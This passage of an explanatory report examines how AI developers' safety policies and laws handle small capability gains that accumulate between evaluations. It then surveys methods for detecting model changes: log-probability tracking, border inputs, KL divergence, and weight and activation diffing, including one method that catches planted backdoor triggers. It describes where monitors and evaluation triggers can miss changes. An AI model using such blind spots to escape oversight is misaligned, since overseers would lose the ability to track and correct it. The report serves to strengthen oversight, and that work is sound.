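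The first version of Anthropic's policy quantified the margin as a sixfold buffer in effective compute. With evaluations at every fourfold increase, this left a factor of 1.5 to cover response time, noise and elicitation together. At ninefold growth a year, that is only about ten weeks of progress. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024.

Version 3.4 has no comparable assessment cycle for individual models. Its risk reports, due every three to six months, cover models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date might not be covered until the next report, up to seven months later, which is about as long as the worst case under version 2.2.

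Two kinds of extra analysis can shorten the wait. Anthropic separately analyses newly released models that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It gives no number to define that phrase, unlike "notably more capable" in version 2.2. The company also publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models already analysed. The 30 days run from the determination, not from the day staff start to use the model, so a gain that nobody notices doesn't start the 30-day period.

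How well the first provision catches accumulated gains depends on which models count as already analysed. If Anthropic releases small updates without a risk analysis, each new version is still compared with the last analysed model, and the gains add up until one version is clearly more capable than that model. But an analysis in a system card, the document that Anthropic publishes with a new model, also counts. If each card contains a brief analysis, every version becomes the reference for the next, and a series of modest steps might never include a "significantly more capable" one. Under version 2.2, only a comprehensive assessment made a model the new reference.

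The burden of proof has changed as well. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated research counts as met if the company determines that it is. A noisy evaluation therefore no longer leads to stronger safeguards by default.

### A threshold on the rate of progress

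Version 3.4 also has a threshold that depends on how fast AI capabilities improve. One way Anthropic can reach its threshold for automated research is if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, and there is a plausible case that automated research accounts for much of the doubling.

The choice of baseline keeps this threshold from creeping upwards. Anthropic compares the current rate both with the rate it would expect and with the fastest one it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If it compared each year only with the year before, two 1.4-fold increases would nearly double the rate without either counting as a doubling. But the threshold misses gains that accumulate at a steady rate. Ninefold growth every year could continue for a decade without crossing it, and only the thresholds for specific dangerous abilities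 would apply.

According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this point, and it invited METR to examine the claim. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just short of a doubling, but its interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If the interval kept the same proportions, the estimate would have to reach about 2.5 to show that the rate had doubled and fall below about 1.4 to show that it had not, and anything in between would be a matter of judgement. After reading the assessment and the policy, Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to a comment that thezvi reproduces.

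Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report within weeks on where the company stood relative to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Two weeks later, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article, cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

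The assessment also shows that a company can finish new models while evaluators are still working. METR was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Of the internal models METR examined, Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. If METR had spent those 11 weeks evaluating a single version, its results would have been one or two models out of date by the end.

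### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The condition in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework that an update's gain be "unexpectedly significant" has another problem besides the missing reference version. If updates steadily add 2 points each, the developer expects each gain, so no update meets the condition, however large the total becomes. The framework's provision for deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold could catch the accumulated gain, if the developer tracks how close the model has come.

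OpenAI has since begun to publish repeated measurements that make such tracking possible, giving its success rates on research tasks in March and October. It also argues that the law should require AI companies to track and report signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

Google DeepMind came closest to writing the margin rule into a policy. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, it aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also planned "early warning evaluations", with an alarm level low enough to show when a model might become dangerous before the next round. In February 2025 it replaced both intervals with a commitment to regularly evaluate its most powerful models and any that show an exceptional increase in capability. It kept the idea of early warnings, but without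 a stated interval, nobody outside the company can calculate how much growth in capability the alarm level has to allow for.

### Whether the law adds up successive changes

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A company that modifies somebody else's model can become its provider under the Act. Under an indicative test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

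Suppose a company fine-tunes a model four times, each time with 10% of the original compute. Together the changes use 40%, which is over the one-third threshold, but none passes it alone. The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification", which doesn't make clear whether to add them up. This is less of a problem for the original developer, because the Commission treats its later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, whatever the size of the change. Compute is also a poor measure of what a modification adds, since fine-tuning can bring out a skill with a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training.

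The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, deals with accumulation more directly. Signatories set trigger points for lighter evaluations between full assessments, based on measures such as elapsed time, training compute or access to new tools. They can also skip part of the full assessment for a model that is as safe as a reference model. Among other requirements, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The reference model must have gone through a full assessment itself, unless it was on the market before the code appeared, so a long chain of models, each compared only with the one before, should not qualify. The remaining weakness is the margin of error, because a small benchmark can't distinguish a negligible difference from one of several points.

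California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Each developer decides when a modification is substantial and explains how in its own safety framework. One developer could measure the change since its last published report and another the change since its last release, and only the first method would catch small changes that add up. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting the original training and all later fine-tuning. It doesn't require a similar running total for the changes that trigger a new report.

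### The case for judgement

Developers have reasons for avoiding rigid triggers. Anthropic's most accurate tests change often, and the company argued in 2024 that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. It now also considers specific lists of controls too rigid for future models. It has revised its threshold for automated research several times because, in its words, the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

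Time is another reason not to evaluate every update. If a full evaluation takes a month, a team that evaluates every quarter spends a third of its time on it, and a team that evaluates every monthly update does nothing else. Anthropic therefore expects to analyse similar models together. This saves work at little risk if the analysis covers the most capable model in the group, but an analysis of an early model can miss the later growth that the evaluation should find.

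Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, divided opinion. GovAI notes that Anthropic had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. In a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*, someone at Anthropic expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy. thezvi replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if the design rests on flexibility and strong arguments, and Anthropic can change the policy at any time, everything depends on trust.

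Most of the developers' reasons concern how to test a model, and they are persuasive on that point. They are weaker reasons for not specifying which earlier version to compare a model against, or how long it can go without a full assessment. A developer could commit to both in one sentence and still choose new tests for every round.

### Models that keep learning in deployment

A model that keeps learning while people use it has no clear versions to test. The margin rule still applies, but how fast the model's capabilities grow depends more on how much it learns than on how many months pass. A popular model might learn as much in a week as a little-used one does in a year, so a calendar trigger would suit neither.

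A developer could instead set a learning budget. If trials showed that a model gains at most 1 point per million conversations it learns from, and the margin left 8 points for growth, the developer could allow 8 million conversations between one evaluation and the response to the next. Learning would then stop until the model passed, so the developer would again have a frozen version, at least for as long as the evaluation takes.

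The problem is harder if each customer has a separate copy that learns from that customer's work. Suppose 1,000 copies gain 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A test of one random copy would typically show a small gain or none, while the most improved copy would have gained about 12 points. The developer can't fully test all 1,000, and the copies that learn most about a dangerous subject may belong to the customers who are most interested in it. Quickly testing every copy and then fully evaluating the highest scorers would help find them, though some copies would score high by chance.

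A developer could also have a test copy learn from the same kind of material as customers' copies, but faster, and evaluate it first. If the test copy stays far enough ahead to leave time for evaluation and a response, the developer can see a gain before customers have it. This works only as long as the test material resembles what customers teach their copies, and privacy rules may keep the developer from checking this.

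Legal triggers would also need to change. California's reporting duty starts with the release of a new or substantially modified version of a model, but a model that changes a little every hour has no obvious release date.

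## Detecting that a model has changed without measuring what it can do

A full capability evaluation can take weeks, so a developer who wants to run one only when a model has changed enough needs a faster way to detect change. Test scores are a poor signal because they discard most of the information in a model's output. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If an update raises the probability of a right answer from 70% to 72%, the model still gives the same answer at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token. The score stays the same, but anyone who can read the probabilities can see the difference. Change detection uses such differences to test whether a model's outputs have changed, but it doesn't test whether the model has improved.

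### One letter in, one token out

Many people use models through an API, a connection to servers that a provider controls, and the provider can change the model without telling them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a cheap way to notice:

1. Send the model the single letter "x" several times, asking for one token in reply. Record the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which some providers return on request.
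2. Do the same again later.
3. Average each token's values within each batch, take the absolute difference between the two batches, and average these differences over all the tokens.
4. Shuffle the replies into two random groups many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a larger difference than the real one.

The last step is necessary because the probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same.

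To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered copies of a model. Some were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step. Others had a fraction of their weights removed (pruning) or random noise added. The fine-tuning examples come from real conversations with GPT-4 and resemble what the models already produce, which makes the changes hard to detect.

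The next table gives results for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a larger difference than comparing the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1. The costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
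| Log Probability Tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Scores on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% intervals of the first two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in overall accuracy. Log Probability Tracking was much more sensitive to pruning, though. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when a copy had lost about one weight in 1,000, while the algebra method reached it only when about one in 16 was lost. The algebra method compared accuracy question by question. A developer who looked only at the total score would probably detect even less, because gains on some questions would cancel losses on others.

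All the methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. After one training step, the LoRA version of one small model was about 3,000 times closer to the original than the version with ordinary fine-tuning.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a model) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of which a provider confirmed. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's and flagged a change only when the difference was far above the endpoint's normal fluctuation, so a slow series of small updates could have passed unnoticed.

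### Inputs on the border between two answers

Most providers don't return token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the output tokens. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output.

A short calculation shows why a tie is so sensitive. A model gives each token a raw score, or logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If only two tokens matter, their logits differ by g and the temperature is T, the first token has probability

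P = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)).

Suppose an update raises g from 0 to 0.001. At a temperature of 1, P rises from 50% to 50.025%, a change that would take millions of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, P rises to 73%, and at 0.0001 to almost 100%. If g had been 1 before the update, the model would have chosen the first token almost every time at these low temperatures, before and after the update.

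B3IT finds border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then takes 50 reference samples for each of five border inputs. Each later check takes three samples per input and compares them with the reference. If two tokens are exactly tied on each input, an unchanged model would give the same token all three times on a given input a quarter of the time, but on all five inputs only about once in 1,000 checks.

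On nine models in an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT had an overall AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The next-best method that uses only output text had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. In a live trial on 53 endpoints over 23 days, it found lasting changes on eight. In the clearest case, the provider had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one, which its public log confirmed.

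B3IT keeps a fixed reference, so it can detect a series of updates that are too small to notice individually, but it can't measure their total size well. Once an update has broken a tie, the model usually gives the same single token after further updates too, so one update and twelve can look alike. A developer who wants to know how much a model has changed needs a measure that keeps growing as changes add up.

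### Why ten small updates can make a large one

KL divergence is such a measure. It starts with text that the original model wrote and compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the next token at each position:

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

Here P(x) is the original's probability for token x, Q(x) is the new version's, and the sum covers all tokens. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical, and it grows as the new version gives less probability to what the original would write. *QDA* (2026), a study of automated model compression, applies it to a whole model by averaging it over texts on mathematics, science, code and general writing.

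Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and an update raises the first to 50.7%. The divergence between the versions before and after the update is 0.0001. Ten such updates in the same direction raise the probability to 57.1%. The divergences for the ten individual updates add up to about 0.001, but the divergence between the first and last versions is about 0.01, ten times as much.

For small changes, divergence is proportional to the square of the distance between the two versions. Ten equal steps in a straight line cover ten times the distance of one step and therefore produce 100 times its divergence. If the steps go in independent random directions, the typical distance is only √10 times as long, so the divergence is about ten times that of one step:

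| Path of the ten updates | Sum of the step values | Divergence from start to finish |
|---|---|---|
| All in one direction | 0.001 | about 0.01 |
| Independent random directions | 0.001 | about 0.001 on average |
| Five in one direction, then five back | 0.001 | 0 |

Nagaraj (2026) points out in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* that the sum measures a model's total activity, not its distance from the starting version. The sum is neither an upper nor a lower limit on that distance.

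A developer who keeps every version could use this to test premise 3, that updates push in one direction, as it applies to the model's outputs. The developer would divide the divergence between the first and last versions by the sum of the divergences between consecutive versions. For ten equal updates, a result near 10 means they all pushed in the same direction, a result near 1 suggests their directions were random, and a result near 0 means they mostly cancelled out.

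The TinyChange experiments also measured how far fine-tuning moved a model's weights. After 16 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the weights of a model with half a billion parameters were 10 times as far from the original as after one step, and after 256 steps they were about 270 times as far. Equal steps in random directions would have moved them only 4 and 16 times as far, which suggests that the steps largely pointed the same way. The steps must have varied in size, though, because 256 equal steps can cover at most 256 times the distance of one. The model was also trained on only one kind of data, so the result is weak evidence about separate updates with different aims.

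Very small divergences are hard to calculate accurately. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested the standard function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on two compressed models that were almost identical to their originals. Rounding made the function understate the average divergence by 19.0% for one model and 4.4% for the other. Errors of this size are small compared with the tenfold difference in the example, but rounding could completely hide a much smaller step.

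Nagaraj proves that any monitor that watches outputs with a finite resolution will miss some changes to a model's weights, even with better arithmetic. Every version of a model has a region of nearby weights whose outputs differ from its own by too little for the monitor to detect. The proof shows that this region doesn't shrink as the resolution gets coarser, but it doesn't give the region's size, so the undetectable changes could be far too small to matter.

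As with test scores, a series of small changes could go undetected indefinitely if each version is compared only with the one before it. If every version is instead compared with the same fixed reference, changes that keep shifting the outputs in the same direction eventually become detectable.

### A change is not necessarily a gain

Divergence shows that a model's outputs have changed, but not whether they are better or worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) measured the divergence of 69 compressed copies of two models and tested the copies on programming, mathematics and other tasks. Across all the copies, those with higher divergence tended to score lower, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the copies closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00 for one model and a nonsignificant −0.24 for the other.

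Their explanation splits a change in score into two parts. If v of a test's N answers switch between right and wrong, and a share f of the switches are improvements, then

change in score = v(2f − 1)/N.

In the running example, an update might switch 20 of 200 answers. If 12 become right and 8 become wrong, the score rises by 2 points, and if 8 become right and 12 become wrong, it falls by 2. Near the original model, divergence correlated with the number of switches (0.94 for one model and 0.55 for the other), but hardly at all with whether the answers became right or wrong. Training, unlike compression, is meant to improve a model, so the direction might be more predictable after training, but a developer would have to test that.

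New server software or different chips can also alter the probabilities even if the model is the same, and Chauvin and colleagues say that Log Probability Tracking can't distinguish these changes from a model update. A developer can avoid the confusion by running both versions on the same machines, but an outsider usually can't.

With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) asks a model the same question about the statistician R. A. Fisher with and without the dots after his initials. Given enough answers, an ordinary test returns a p-value close to zero. The paper proposes specifying a set of irrelevant variations in advance and testing whether the observed difference exceeds what they produce. A developer could similarly measure how much harmless changes, such as a move to new servers, alter a model's responses,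 then test whether an update alters them more.

A sensitive detector also becomes less informative to a developer as updates become more frequent. A developer that ships an update every week already knows the model has changed, so it learns nothing new from a correct alarm each week. Measuring how much the model has changed since the last full evaluation is then more useful. Outsiders can still use a yes-or-no alarm to detect an update that the provider didn't announce.

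But outsiders often lack the necessary data. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned probabilities, and those covered only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. B3IT works more widely and found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because they didn't show the first token of the output.

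### Looking inside the model

A developer has the model's weights and can examine what an update changed, which researchers call model diffing. The simplest methods still use outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same texts, compares their logits at every position and ranks the tokens by how much the fine-tuning affected them. If the top-ranked tokens are mostly chemical terms, the training probably involved chemistry.

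Other methods compare activations, the numbers that a network calculates internally as it processes text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one, the Activation Difference Lens, which averages the difference between two models' activations over the first few tokens of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. Another AI model then uses the result to describe what the fine-tuning was for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject leaves readable traces in these differences, and notes that fine-tuned models generally stay remarkably close to their original weights. Even a small change in weights can therefore reveal what a model was fine-tuned for.

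A second method, Watch the Weights, subtracts the old weights from the new ones and finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer's output most. In tests on models with hidden triggers planted by fine-tuning, it caught up to 100% of the requests that contained a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of the others. The same directions revealed which subjects commercial fine-tuning had focused on. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* warns that the studies' results can't be compared because they use different models and measures.

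More detailed methods break activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and look for features whose activity has changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that it is hard to attribute a feature to the fine-tuning itself, because the feature might reflect the new data rather than a change in the model. One remedy is to change the data and the model in separate stages, so researchers can see which one made the feature appear.

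These methods can suggest what an update was about, but not how much better the model became at it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) comes closer to measuring capability. Starting from a base model, it uses interpretable components to try to reconstruct what changed in a version trained to reason at length, then measures how much of the trained version's performance the reconstruction recovers. Its hypothesis is that the training mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has. If so, a small internal change could produce a large gain in performance.

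### Using a change signal to start a full evaluation

Chauvin and colleagues propose Log Probability Tracking as a continuous first stage that prompts a deeper investigation when it detects a shift. This avoids the circularity of triggers based on observed improvement, because a change can be detected without measuring capability.

*QDA* already uses two stages to search for good ways to compress a model. Every candidate gets a divergence score within minutes, and only a few promising ones get a longer test. In its experiments, divergence and accuracy ranked 82% of candidate pairs in the same order. That is good enough to guide a search, where a mistake means a slightly worse compressed model, but a mistake in a safety evaluation could leave a dangerous gain untested.

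The choice of rule strongly affects when the second stage starts. Nagaraj describes two rules for recording a change in a model that keeps learning. The first adds up the divergence of each step since the last record, and the second measures the divergence directly from the last recorded version. Suppose the limit is 0.005 and each update has a divergence of 0.0001 in the same direction. The direct rule triggers at the eighth update. The summing rule triggers after about 50 updates, when the model's divergence from the last recorded version is around 50 times the limit. Nagaraj also applies a CUSUM chart to the step values, with an allowance for normal adaptation. If every step is smaller than that allowance, the chart stays at zero however far the model moves.

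The direct rule also reduces spending on full evaluations when the changes mostly cancel out. If the updates go in random directions, it triggers a full evaluation after about 50 updates instead of eight.

How much capability can a model gain before it reaches the limit? Pinsker's inequality, which Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, use to interpret divergences, gives an upper bound:

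largest change in the probability of any outcome ≤ √(KL/2).

For a multiple-choice question with a one-token answer, a divergence of 0.0001 allows a change of at most 0.7 percentage points, and 0.01 allows at most 7.1. Token divergences add up over a longer answer, so 0.0001 per token allows a change of up to 16 points over 500 tokens. At 0.01 per token, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the change.

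In practice the effect is often much smaller than the bound. When Helcig and colleagues added random noise to models' weights, accuracy stayed at its original level as long as the divergence was below 0.01. But unlike random noise, training is meant to improve a model, and it can concentrate its effect on the few tokens that decide whether a task succeeds.

In the 32-step task, raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% increased the chance of finishing from 19% to 73%. That change in reliability corresponds to a divergence of at least 0.041 per step. If each step takes 100 tokens, the average divergence could be as low as 0.0004 per token, less than a tenth of the 0.005 limit, so the monitor would report only a minor change.

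A developer can reduce this risk by measuring divergence separately on texts from each dangerous domain, and on whole tasks as well as single tokens. Model diffing can help the developer choose which evaluation to run first. But a small divergence can't rule out a large gain on long tasks, so developers should use divergence only to run a full evaluation sooner, not as a substitute for a fixed maximum interval between full evaluations.
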